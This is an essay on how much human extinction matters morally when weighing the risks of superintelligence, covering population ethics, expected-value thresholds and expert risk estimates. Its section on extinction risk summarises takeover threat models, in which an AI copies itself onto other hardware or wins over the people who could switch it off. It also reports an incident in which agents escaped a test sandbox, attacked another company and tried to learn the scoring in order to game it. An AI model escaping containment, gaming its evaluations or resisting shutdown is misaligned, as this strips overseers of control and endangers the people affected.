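# The Moral Weight of Human Extinction in the Ethics of Advanced AI

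## What human extinction means and how it enters the ethics of AI

Human extinction is the permanent end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Writers have asked what would be bad about it since at least the early nineteenth century, when Mary Shelley wrote *The Last Man*, a novel about a plague that leaves one survivor. The question now has practical importance because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. Some people at these companies say it could kill everyone. How much of that risk is worth taking, and how long it would be worth waiting to reduce it, depend in part on how much it matters that humanity continues.

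In a thought experiment from the philosophical literature, engineers build an AI about as capable as a person. It improves itself until it is a superintelligence and discovers physics that no human could follow. Within a week everyone on Earth is dead, by means nobody ever understands, and the AI then harvests the atoms in their bodies. Even if this scenario is unlikely, we can ask what exactly would be bad about it.

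One clear reason human extinction would be bad is that more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, many of them dying in pain or terror. But the philosopher Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that many people think this can't be the only reason, since billions will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody would outlive the dead, which raises the question of how much that should matter.

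### Which humanity?

In the thought experiment, the AI outlives the people it kills, so whether humanity has gone extinct depends on what "humanity" means. If it means *Homo sapiens*, humanity is extinct. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in their 2021 paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use "human" more widely, for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A being has moral status if it, or its interests, matter morally in their own right.) On that usage, humanity survives if the AI counts as our descendant and has at least comparable moral status, even though it murdered eight billion people. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Nick Bostrom uses "humanity" more widely still, for Earth-originating intelligent life. The AI is intelligent and came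 from Earth, so on his usage humanity survives even if the AI feels nothing.

Two people can both say that we must prevent human extinction, then, while one of them works towards the very thing the other fears.

Mogensen thinks the right definition of human extinction depends on why one cares about it. He imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, descended from scans of people, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many of us would hesitate to call that extinction. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will probably count descendants as human only if they closely resemble present people. But someone who mainly wants good values to govern the future can accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for the right reasons.

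He adds that such puzzles fade if we ask only about the near future, because the nearer the date, the more likely it is that the answer is the same under every reading of "humanity". This works for an engineered pandemic but much less well for an AI takeover, where the AI that causes the extinction is also a candidate successor to humanity and could be one within years. The plain biological meaning at least leaves the moral standing of AI successors to be settled by argument rather than by definition.

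Extinction also differs from *existential catastrophe*, the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Extinction is one way that loss could happen. It could also happen if people survived but were permanently ruled by machines that ignored their interests. If *Homo sapiens* died out but left successors whose lives went wonderfully, the extinction might not be an existential catastrophe.

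Writers on AI often group extinction with other irreversible catastrophes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment under the "extinction doctrine", on the ground that all are of similar size and equally irrevocable. The paper also cites the researcher David Dalrymple, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. The grouping works well for measuring lost potential but rather badly for counting deaths, since a subjugated population might live out its natural span.

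### Going extinct and being extinct

*Going extinct* is the process by which the last people die or have no children. *Being extinct* is the lasting state in which there are no people. The distinction is like that between dying and being dead, and a person can dread one without dreading the other.

A different scenario separates the process of extinction from the state that results. Suppose the superintelligence persuades everyone, by arguments they freely accept, to stop having children, and the species dies out over about 120 years. Nobody is killed, but the end state is the same as if the superintelligence had killed everyone. Anyone who still thinks something terrible has happened must object to that state, or to the loss of what would have filled the centuries after.

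Views about extinction fall into three groups based on this distinction. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct harms people. On a *further-loss view*, it is also bad because of what is lost once there are no people, which might be future lives, art, or projects that take many generations. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, even if most ways of getting there are wrong. Nearly everyone who holds such a view would also condemn the week of killing.

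The difference can be shown on a graph with the number of deaths during that week on the horizontal axis and the badness of the situation on the vertical axis. Nearly everyone agrees that the line rises with the number of deaths, but they disagree about what happens at the last death. For an equivalence theorist, the line levels off there, because extinction is just the catastrophe with the highest possible death toll. For a further-loss theorist, it jumps upwards by an amount that depends on what the lost future was worth. Derek Parfit thought the step from 99% dead to 100% was far greater than the step from peace to 99%. For a pro-extinctionist, the line falls, because human misery has stopped and so has the damage people do to other species, though a pro-extinctionist who thinks this outcome better need not think it good.

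Much of this stems from a disagreement about whose interests count when we compare outcomes. From a *person-affecting perspective*, we judge outcomes by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. From an *impersonal perspective*, we judge them by all the value they contain, including the value in the lives of people who will exist only if we choose a certain way. Suppose a woman will be born in 2150 and have a good life if humanity survives. In person-affecting terms, her absence is a loss to nobody, because if she never exists, she cannot miss out. In impersonal terms, a world without her can be worse because it lacks her life. The best-known impersonal theory is the *total view*, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing.

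The person-affecting perspective often goes with equivalence views, and the impersonal one with further-loss views, but not always. Someone might think the end of music and science a great loss in itself without caring how many future lives there are. Someone else might add up all the value in the future, expect most of it to be suffering, and conclude that it would be better if humanity ended. An impersonal sum can also include beings other than humans. Mogensen counts every being with moral status, including animals and possible digital minds, and notes that an engineered pandemic that killed all humans would be unlikely to kill distantly related animals.

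All this concerns how good or bad outcomes are, which is a separate question from whether an act is wrong. If an asteroid killed everyone, that would be a disaster, but nobody would have done anything wrong. A company that took a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone might have done something very wrong even if nothing bad came of it. Mogensen compares only outcomes, assuming that the comparison has some bearing on what we ought to do and allowing that other things may too. Pro-extinctionists rely on the same distinction when they say that an empty world would be better but that nobody may kill to bring it about.

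### From a value to a decision

An argument about building superintelligence needs a value for human survival, a probability that AI would end it, some estimate of the benefit if things go well, and a rule for turning these into a decision. The simplest rule is expected value. Call the benefit of success B and the loss from extinction L, both measured against a world that does not build the system, and let p be the probability of extinction. Suppose for simplicity that those are the only two results. Building then has positive expected value when

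(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L).

If the loss (L) is as large as the benefit (B), the tolerable risk is anything under 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold drops to 10%, and at 999 times it drops to 0.1%. An equivalence theorist includes in L only the harm to the people who die. A further-loss theorist who expects an enormous future also includes the loss of that future, which can shrink the threshold to almost nothing. But the same future may also increase B, if AI would make it much better or protect it from other dangers, and this would raise the threshold. This is why Mogensen says that even people who are confident that survival is good need to know *how* good it is before they can weigh extinction risk against other priorities.

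The calculation leaves out the risk that humanity goes extinct even without advanced AI, and the option of building it later. Some people reject expected value because they think caution should count for more, and others think nobody may impose such a gamble on people who have not agreed to it, regardless of its expected value.

Comparing extinction with survival also raises a puzzle. If humanity escapes extinction on some date, the same cause might strike a little later, just as a pedestrian who survives being hit by a bus might die of the injuries within weeks. Mogensen, who raises the problem, takes survival up to a chosen date as given and asks how well the future is then likely to go, without assuming that extinction follows soon after. The problem matters for AI because a pause might only delay the same takeover by a year, in which case it gains only that year.

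### Why some researchers expect extinction, and how likely they think it is

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the case for expecting extinction, which starts from the alignment problem, the unsolved technical problem of making a very capable system act on its operators' goals. People who hold this view think companies will build superintelligence before anyone solves this problem, and that a system far better than humans at planning would defeat every attempt to regain control. It might copy itself onto other hardware or win over the people who could switch it off. Humans might also lose control without a struggle, as armies and firms hand over one decision after another to AI for fear of rivals who already have. Many leaders of AI companies agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would overpower humans, but they are more hopeful that a solution will arrive in time. Other experts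 doubt that AI will acquire such powers and expect it to take over much human work in a still recognisable economy.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it. This is decent evidence that current containment can fail, but it is little evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone, which is the least supported part of the case for extinction risk.

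In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a superintelligence could trick someone into making and releasing a lethal virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, answers that the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody has stated the prediction in a form that evidence could refute.

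Estimates of the danger vary widely, as do their time limits and conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within a decade, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% over the same period not unreasonable, and added, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that nobody knows how to estimate it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he himself finds absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, with no time limit stated, and a reported 70%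 within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak up, and most of them work or have worked on safety, so their estimates show what some insiders believe but not what is typical.

The nearest thing to an estimate by AI researchers of the chance of human extinction from AI is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which polled people who had published in six leading AI venues in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the question's wording and the results of the previous round, in 2023, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Respondents gave a probability for human extinction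 *or* a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, so the figure is closer to an estimate of existential catastrophe, and it doesn't show how much of that risk is extinction. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert said 10% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so each forecaster should consider it no more likely. The AI Impacts survey also found 10%, but it asked a different question, so the match is a coincidence.

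Medians also hide the spread of answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points to the December 2024 survey's quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% as evidence that the field can't agree on anything. How much the disagreement matters depends on the value of survival. Suppose, generously, that these figures are probabilities of extinction alone. If the loss from extinction is only as large as the benefit of building, all three fall well under the 50% threshold and the simple sum favours building. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold drops to 10%, so the sum favours building at the lower quartile and not building at the upper one, while the median is exactly at the threshold. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.1%, and a researcher who answers 1% is already at ten times that level and has the same reason to refuse as one who answers 25%.

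## The loss of lives that would never be lived

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Out of eight billion people, that war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors too would add only 80 million deaths. But Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If its whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Killing the survivors would also prevent the rest of that history, including all the lives people could have lived in it.

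Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. One cares most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and thinks the highest achievements are still to come. The other, the classical utilitarians, cares about the sum of happiness. They would claim, as Sidgwick (1907) did in *The Methods of Ethics*, that the destruction of mankind would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes. Sidgwick had in mind a universal refusal to have children. Nobody would have to die early in that case, so on his view the harm lies in the happiness that nobody will ever feel.

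The utilitarian argument has three premises:

1. Adding a good life makes an outcome better, other things equal.
2. If humanity survives, a vast number of people will probably live good lives, and these will far outweigh the bad ones.
3. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.

So extinction would be vastly bad, over and above the harm to the people who die.

This loss is easier to appreciate looking backwards. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks what the world would have lost if humanity had ended in 1900. It would have lost everything good in the lives of everyone born since, including his readers. Fanciullo thinks the welfare of future lives is the only thing that makes humanity's future valuable. Others, such as Johann Frick, think humanity also has final value (value for its own sake), but Fanciullo points out that even they should accept that the quality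 of future lives contributes to the value of humanity's future.

### How many lives?

In a 1983 essay on nuclear war, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the number of people yet to come at about 500 trillion. He assumed that the population would remain at about five billion, that people would live about 100 years, and that humanity would last ten million years, roughly what a successful species can expect. Other estimates use the same multiplication with different inputs, except those that include settlement beyond Earth.

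| Estimate | Main assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Today's population, for the million years a typical mammal species lasts | 80 trillion |
| Carl Sagan | About five billion people, for ten million years | 500 trillion |
| Nick Bostrom, Earth only | One billion people, for a billion years | 10^16 (10,000 trillion) |
| Nick Bostrom, digital people | Computers across the reachable universe, running simulated human minds | 10^58 |

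The last estimate, 10^58 lives, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and depends on several assumptions. Spacecraft must be able to reach other galaxies and turn the energy of their stars into computing power, no other civilization can have got there first, and computers must be able to run human minds. A simulated life must also matter as much as one lived in a body. If simulated people have no conscious experience, the estimate counts only runs of a computer program.

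All four figures describe what could happen, and the expected number of lives may be far lower. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, forever, it would complete nine more centuries on average. At today's population, that means about 70 billion further lives of 100 years each, or about one seven-thousandth of Sagan's figure.

A number like 10^58 can dominate a calculation even if it is almost certainly wrong. Someone who gives it a probability of one in 10^30 should still expect 10^28 lives from it, which is 20 trillion times Sagan's 500 trillion. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) worries that this reasoning might make it permissible, or even obligatory, to make everyone drastically worse off for the tiniest chance that the species survives forever, a conclusion she calls fanatical. People who reject that conclusion can still accept that good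 lives add value, but they can't simply multiply that value by any probability, however small, and act on the result.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) ask *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* and answer "not in standard population models". In a summary, Alexandrie explains that the long-run case for putting extinction risk first relies on an assumption about the global population. If the survivors' descendants become as numerous as people would have been without the war, the war makes very little difference to the far future. But if every later generation is only 1% of the size it would have been, the 99% war also prevents 99% of future lives, and killing the survivors prevents only the remaining 1%. In that case the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, as most people think, even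 if all we care about is the sum of happiness.

### Three ways of adding up lives

Even if the future would be long and populous, we might doubt that adding good lives makes it better. We can suppose that each of Sagan's 500 trillion people would have a lifetime wellbeing of 10, on a scale where lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not. Apart from the harm to people now alive, how much would be lost if they never existed?

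On the total view, the value of the future is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. For 500 trillion people with an average welfare of 10, that is five quadrillion, and extinction loses all of it. If the number of people doubles, so does the loss. Sidgwick chose this method knowingly, saying that the ideal population is not the one with the highest average happiness. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin lists this passage among three errors that he says Sidgwick introduced within a few pages.

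On the average view, one outcome is better than another if and only if its average wellbeing is higher. The value of the 500 trillion future lives therefore depends on the wellbeing of everyone else. Suppose those lives would have an average wellbeing of 10, and the 100 billion people who have lived up to now have an average of 8. Adding the future people raises the average for all of history to about 9.9996, so survival is better than extinction by almost two points. If the average up to now is 12, adding them lowers it to about 10.0004, and extinction is better. The number of future people hardly matters in either case, since replacing 500 trillion with 10^58 would change the average by less than a thousandth of a point.

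Parfit's main objection to the average view is a case in which most people's lives are much worse than nothing, and any children they have would suffer slightly less than their parents. Having these children would raise the average, so the average view implies that it would be better to have them, which very few philosophers can believe. Mogensen adds that something similar may be true of the actual world if animals count. Most of the creatures that have ever lived were wild animals, and if their lives were bad on average, the average view could favour human survival even if future human lives were bad, as long as they were less bad.

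On a critical-level view, a new life makes the outcome better only if its wellbeing is above a set threshold. We subtract the threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding. If each future life has a wellbeing of 10 and the threshold is 12, each counts as 10 − 12 = −2, and together they come to minus one quadrillion. With that threshold, extinction is much better than survival, even though every one of those people would have had a life worth living. With a threshold of 5, the same lives come to plus 2.5 quadrillion.

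Critical-level views count a new life as a gain only if its wellbeing is above a threshold, so they can count a good life as a loss, which may seem perverse. One motive for these views is to avoid saying that a huge number of barely good lives could be better than a smaller number of wonderful ones. Another is that many people would prefer one long life with a wellbeing of 10 to two short ones with 5 each, though the two options are equally good on the total view. But with a threshold of 12, adding twelve people at 10 counts as −24, while adding one person in misery at −10 counts as only −22. This implies that we should prefer creating the miserable person to creating the twelve happy ones. Philosophers call such results sadistic conclusions, and they are among Fanciullo's reasons for rejecting critical-level views.

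The threshold matters even more if the future is digital. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of minds copied from scans of human brains, in which copies that exist for only minutes or hours, each to do a single task, do much of the work. Mogensen thinks such a copy's life, however pleasant, would probably fall below any threshold high enough to serve its purpose. Hanson's future might be very good on the total view but a moral catastrophe on a critical-level view.

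### Making people happy and making happy people

Roberts considers a third child she could have had, who would have been happy and whose existence would have made nobody else worse off. She thinks the world is neither better nor worse without that child. McMahan, in *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, notes that most of us think nobody has to have children just because the children would have lives worth living. Jan Narveson summed up the intuition by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". If this intuition is right, Sagan's 500 trillion future people add nothing to the case against extinction.

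The philosopher John Broome showed that this neutrality is hard to state. Suppose Ann exists whatever happens, with a wellbeing of 5, and Ben may or may not exist. If neutrality means that adding Ben is *exactly as good* as not adding him, then a world with Ben at 5 and a world with Ben at 6 are each exactly as good as a world without him. The two worlds with Ben must then be equally good, which is absurd, since Ben is better off at 6 and Ann is no worse off.

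So the defender of neutrality should say instead that the world with Ben is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Now consider three outcomes:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 5 | doesn't exist |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, since it has more total wellbeing and shares it equally. If Ann existing alone were better than the equal pair, it would also be better than the unequal pair, which neutrality rules out. So the equal pair is no worse than Ann existing alone, even though Ann has lost a point and the only other change, Ben's existence, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up bad things and neutralise them.

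Neutrality about extra lives can cancel out good things too. Mogensen changes the numbers so that Ann gains a point when Ben is added, but the result is still no better than Ann existing alone. This is a serious problem for people who want to be neutral about extra lives but think extinction is bad for some other reason, such as the end of science. The neutral lives that come with survival might cancel out the value of the science, making extinction no worse than survival.

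Broome responds by giving up neutrality. Other philosophers keep neutrality but reject the principle that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. That principle seems almost self-evident, so it is hard to reject, but many people find rejecting it easier than believing that childless people have made the world worse.

### Happy and miserable children

Almost nobody is neutral about creating miserable people. If a child would live in agony and die at two, that is a strong reason not to conceive it. Combined with neutrality about creating happy people, this gives the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a life not worth living makes the outcome worse but adding a life worth living doesn't make it better. McMahan coined the label in *Problems of Population Theory*.

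The asymmetry seems to have an alarming consequence. If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable. Their misery counts against continuing and the happiness of everyone else counts for nothing, so it would be better if nobody had children. Mogensen thinks this is a mistake, because it relies on the same principle that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad. (He finds the same gap in David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm.)

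He supports this with another example, which starts with one person at a wellbeing of 5 and adds two people at 1 each. By neutrality, the original world is not better than this one. Lowering one newcomer to −1 and raising the other to 5 then seems an improvement, since one gains more than the other loses. So the original world can't be better than the improved one either, even though the improved one only adds a miserable life and a happy life to it. The asymmetry therefore doesn't commit anyone to preferring extinction, but greedy neutrality still makes it hard to show that survival would be better.

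Jeff McMahan now thinks we should reject the half of the asymmetry about happy children. He considers Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone takes a pill that makes them as happy as possible but infertile. In Roberts's version, people now alive have a wellbeing of 10 if they all take the pill and 8 if many of them don't, but if they all take it, a great many future people who would have had a wellbeing of 10 never exist. McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Since everyone alive would be better off, he says, it must be worse because of the people who would have had good lives.

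We should be a little careful with our reactions to such cases. Roberts finds it hard to believe that people would be happier if none of them could have a baby or enjoy anyone else's. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation that doubts the value of creating happy lives, points out that extinction may seem bad because it frustrates the preferences of people who already exist. It proposes testing our intuitions on a world where everyone freely chooses not to have children. If extinction seems much less terrible there, our original reaction was partly to something other than the lost lives.

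Roberts agrees with McMahan that people who never exist matter for their own sakes, and even that never existing can deprive someone of a benefit. But she holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child suffers its loss in the world where it exists, so the misery makes that world worse, whereas a happy child's loss occurs only in the world where it never exists, so it doesn't count against that world. Her view reproduces the asymmetry without treating merely possible people as unimportant.

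McMahan replies with a case in which we can populate a distant planet. Most of the people there would have good lives (at a welfare level of 10, say), and far fewer would have terrible ones (−10). If only the misery counts, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts answers that populating it is permissible, because each possible person has a much better chance of a good life than a bad one. A parent may take the same kind of gamble for a child who already exists. But she also thinks the resulting world, in which some people really are miserable, is worse than one where the planet stays empty. The same seems to apply to the Earth. Humanity's future will almost certainly contain some miserable lives, so continuing would be permissible but worse than stopping.

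McMahan acknowledges that his own position leads to a dilemma. If our reason to create happy people is weak, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. A strong reason to create them would give us a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept. The dilemma looks less severe if small amounts of value add up. If the wellbeing of future people counts for only 1% as much as that of people now alive, Sagan's 500 trillion future people, with a wellbeing of 10 each, still count for 50 trillion. If eight billion people each lose 5 by dying in the extinction, their total loss is 40 billion, which is 1,250 times smaller.

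Roberts resists this sort of multiplication. She thinks that bringing happy kittens into existence, however many, wouldn't make up for leaving a bobcat kitten to suffer. But her example is about making up for a wrong, so someone could agree with her about it and still think the world would be better with twenty more happy kittens.

### The non-identity problem

Neutrality often rests on the thought that never existing isn't bad for anybody. Parfit showed that this thought causes problems even when future people are certain to exist. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he imagines a technician too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people who would have existed anyway. The technician has harmed them, though their great-grandparents weren't yet alive when the tank went unchecked.

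Big decisions change who exists, which gives rise to the non-identity problem. Suppose a government permits a risky AI system that transforms the economy, changing where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Two centuries later the system fails and kills thousands of people at the age of forty, after lives well worth living. Had the government banned it, different couples would have had different children, and none of the victims would have existed. The decision was therefore not worse for any of them, but surely there is still some objection to it.

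Parfit concluded that the objection to such policies must come from a principle about the quality and quantity of the lives people live, whoever those people are, and not from harm to people in the ordinary sense. He admitted that he hadn't found an acceptable version of such a principle. He also thought it would be best to hide the problem from those who decide about nuclear energy, because they would be more likely to choose well if they wrongly believed that a risky policy was against the interests of its later victims.

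This weakens one objection to the argument from lost lives, that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for somebody. But it doesn't show that more happy people are better than fewer. In a later paper, Parfit begins with cases where the same number of people will exist either way, and holds that it is better if those who exist are the ones whose lives are more worth living. We can agree with that and still think an outcome is neither better nor worse for having an extra happy person in it.

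### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids all these puzzles. Every good life adds value, whoever lives it, and the value of a future is the sum. The view's main problem is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius's *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* states it as the claim that for any population of people with very high wellbeing, there is a better population in which everyone has very low positive wellbeing, other things being equal. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 have a total of one trillion, as do 100 trillion people at 0.01, so adding one more person at 0.01 to the second population makes it the better one. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit imagines that such people never suffer but have nothing except muzak and potatoes.

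Defenders of the total view reply that every theory has some unwelcome implication of this kind. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that we can't avoid the repugnant conclusion without rejecting some other principle. One such argument starts with a million people at wellbeing 100. Raise them all to 101 and add 99 million people at 1. The original million are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this seems better. Now put all 100 million people at 3. Total wellbeing rises from 200 million to 300 million and everyone is equal, so this seems better again. We have now preferred 100 million people at 3 to a million at 100, and by repeating the process we can get as close to muzak and potatoes as we like.

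To avoid the argument's conclusion, we have to deny one of its steps. On the average view, adding the 99 million people makes things worse, since the average falls from 100 to 2. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 12, each newcomer counts as −11. Someone who is neutral about new people can say that adding them doesn't make the world better, even though it benefits everyone already there. Each of these answers has problems we have already seen, and the repugnant conclusion may not be so bad compared with creating tormented people to raise an average.

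Another reply keeps the total view but changes how we measure wellbeing. The philosophers Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have both explored versions in which wellbeing has two components, one for higher goods such as art and understanding, and one for simple pleasures. We compare the higher goods first and look at simple pleasures only to break ties, so no amount of muzak can outweigh a life with friendship or discovery in it. But if we apply this rule strictly, the slightest gain in higher goods outweighs any amount of comfort, which is hard to believe too.

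The repugnant conclusion may also bear directly on human extinction. Sidgwick counted the happiness of all beings that can feel pleasure and pain, including animals. People have greatly reduced the numbers of wild animals. If there would be vastly more animals without us, with lives barely worth living, then on the ordinary total view their combined wellbeing could exceed that of a flourishing human civilisation. Mogensen doesn't claim that it would, and notes that people might one day protect animals from the brightening Sun. But the total view supports human survival only if total wellbeing, counting all sentient beings, would be greater with us than without us.

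### Which theories favour survival?

Mogensen surveys population theories and finds less support for human survival than we might expect. The survey also includes theories on which the distribution of wellbeing matters, or on which things other than wellbeing matter too.

| Theory | Verdict on survival |
|---|---|
| Total view | Enormously good if lives are good on balance, counting animals |
| Critical-level view with a positive threshold | Bad if most of the added lives are below the threshold |
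| Average view | Depends on whether future lives are better than the average elsewhere |
| Procreation asymmetry | Doesn't favour extinction, but makes it hard to show that survival is better |
| Prioritarianism (benefits matter more to the worse off) | Can be good, but bad lives weigh more heavily than equally good ones |
| Egalitarianism (inequality is bad in itself) | Inequality probably counts against survival, though other values may outweigh it |
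| Perfectionism (excellence is good in itself) | May favour a shorter history if average achievement would decline |

The egalitarian verdict depends on how we measure inequality. Suppose one person is at welfare level 10 and another at 20, and we add 998 people at 20. The number of unequal pairs rises from one to 999, so inequality has got worse by that measure. But it has fallen according to the Gini coefficient, a standard measure that adjusts for population size. Mogensen thinks counting unequal pairs is a credible approach, and it implies that inequality gets worse for as long as people keep being born.

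On perfectionism, Mogensen leaves open whether anyone will ever surpass Shakespeare or Bach. He questions Parfit's apparent assumption that only the highest achievements count, which would mean that a longer history could never be a worse one. He finds it more plausible to average, so that a long mediocre stretch can lower the value of the whole history. Similarly, he suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career would arguably have been a greater achievement if it had ended in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*.

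Since nobody knows which theory is right, we might weight each by our confidence in it. This requires a common scale of value, which is controversial. If we have equal confidence in the total view and a critical-level view with a threshold of 12, the result is the same as using a threshold of 6. Sagan's 500 trillion people, each with a welfare level of 10, would then have a total value of plus two quadrillion.

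Mogensen thinks this kind of hedging tends to make us more pessimistic about the value of survival. For example, several plausible theories treat inequality as bad in itself and none treats it as good, so giving some weight to every theory lowers the value we assign to survival. With so many lives at stake, a small change in our confidence in each theory can also reverse the verdict. If we are 20% confident in the total view and 80% confident in the critical-level view, the 500 trillion lives have a value of plus 200 trillion, but at 15% and 85% their value is minus 100 trillion.

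## Reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on counting lives

Many people who are neutral about adding happy people to the world still think human extinction would be terrible. Suppose again that a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children, without making anyone now alive worse off. If the missing lives are no loss, anything bad about this outcome must have another source. Philosophers have looked for that source in the value of humanity itself, in projects that take many generations, in debts to the dead, and in God's plan for creation. Some of these would give us reason to keep humanity going for as long as possible, while others would allow an orderly end once we had finished certain things.

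### Humanity as something to cherish

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity has final value because of its unusual capacities, including complex language, moral understanding, art, science and a sense of history.
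2. The right response to something with final value includes a disposition to preserve it.
3. So we have a reason to preserve humanity, whether or not extra happy lives make the world better.

We expect this disposition in other cases. If someone claimed to value Chartres Cathedral for its own sake but didn't care whether it burned down, we would doubt the claim. But wanting to keep a valuable thing doesn't mean wanting more things like it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon remarked that betraying one friend to make several new ones doesn't show how much you value friendship. So Frick can say that humanity's value is a reason to keep it going but not to make the population bigger. The total view doesn't make this distinction. On that view, a history in which trillions of people all live at once and humanity then ends is as good as one in which the same number of equally happy people live over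 millions of years.

This argument favours indefinite survival, since humanity's value does not run out at any particular date. But Frick wants humanity to flourish rather than grimly carry on, and he thinks the reason to preserve it would presumably give way if our descendants' lives weren't worth living.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended preservation more generally, starting with the paper *A Truth in Conservatism*. He thought we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something slightly better. Suppose a museum could grind up a Rembrandt and use the pigment to make a slightly finer painting. Someone who cares only about the total amount of beauty should agree to this. Cohen would say that such a person values beauty but not the painting itself. If he is right, we shouldn't give up humanity just because something slightly better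 could take its place.

A conservative can accept that this principle favours whatever happens to exist, which can look like a bias. If evolution had produced a different intelligent species, its philosophers would have had the same reason to preserve that one. Similarly, parents wouldn't exchange their child for one with better prospects, though they would have felt the same about any other child they had had, and few people think they should stop feeling this way. However, Cohen allowed that a big enough improvement can justify a loss, and a reason to keep what exists is not a reason to have created it. Like Frick's argument, the principle favours keeping humanity for as long as humanity remains valuable.

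### What is humanity, apart from human beings?

Unlike a painting, humanity can be preserved only by replacing its members. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, thinks this is a problem for Frick, who says that cherishing a thing doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. If "humanity" has its dictionary meaning of all living human beings, there is only one humanity and there couldn't be more, so Frick must be talking about individual humans. But then we could cherish every human alive and create no more, and humanity would die out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this.

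Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx, which we can preserve without building a second one. Valuing a forest doesn't commit us to having more forests, but it does commit us to planting new trees as the old ones die. This comparison does much to defend Frick's view, because it explains why we would have a reason to have some children without having a reason to have as many as possible, just as a forest needn't be as dense as possible. It doesn't settle how many people are enough, but a conservationist can know that felling every tree would destroy a forest without knowing how many trees make one.

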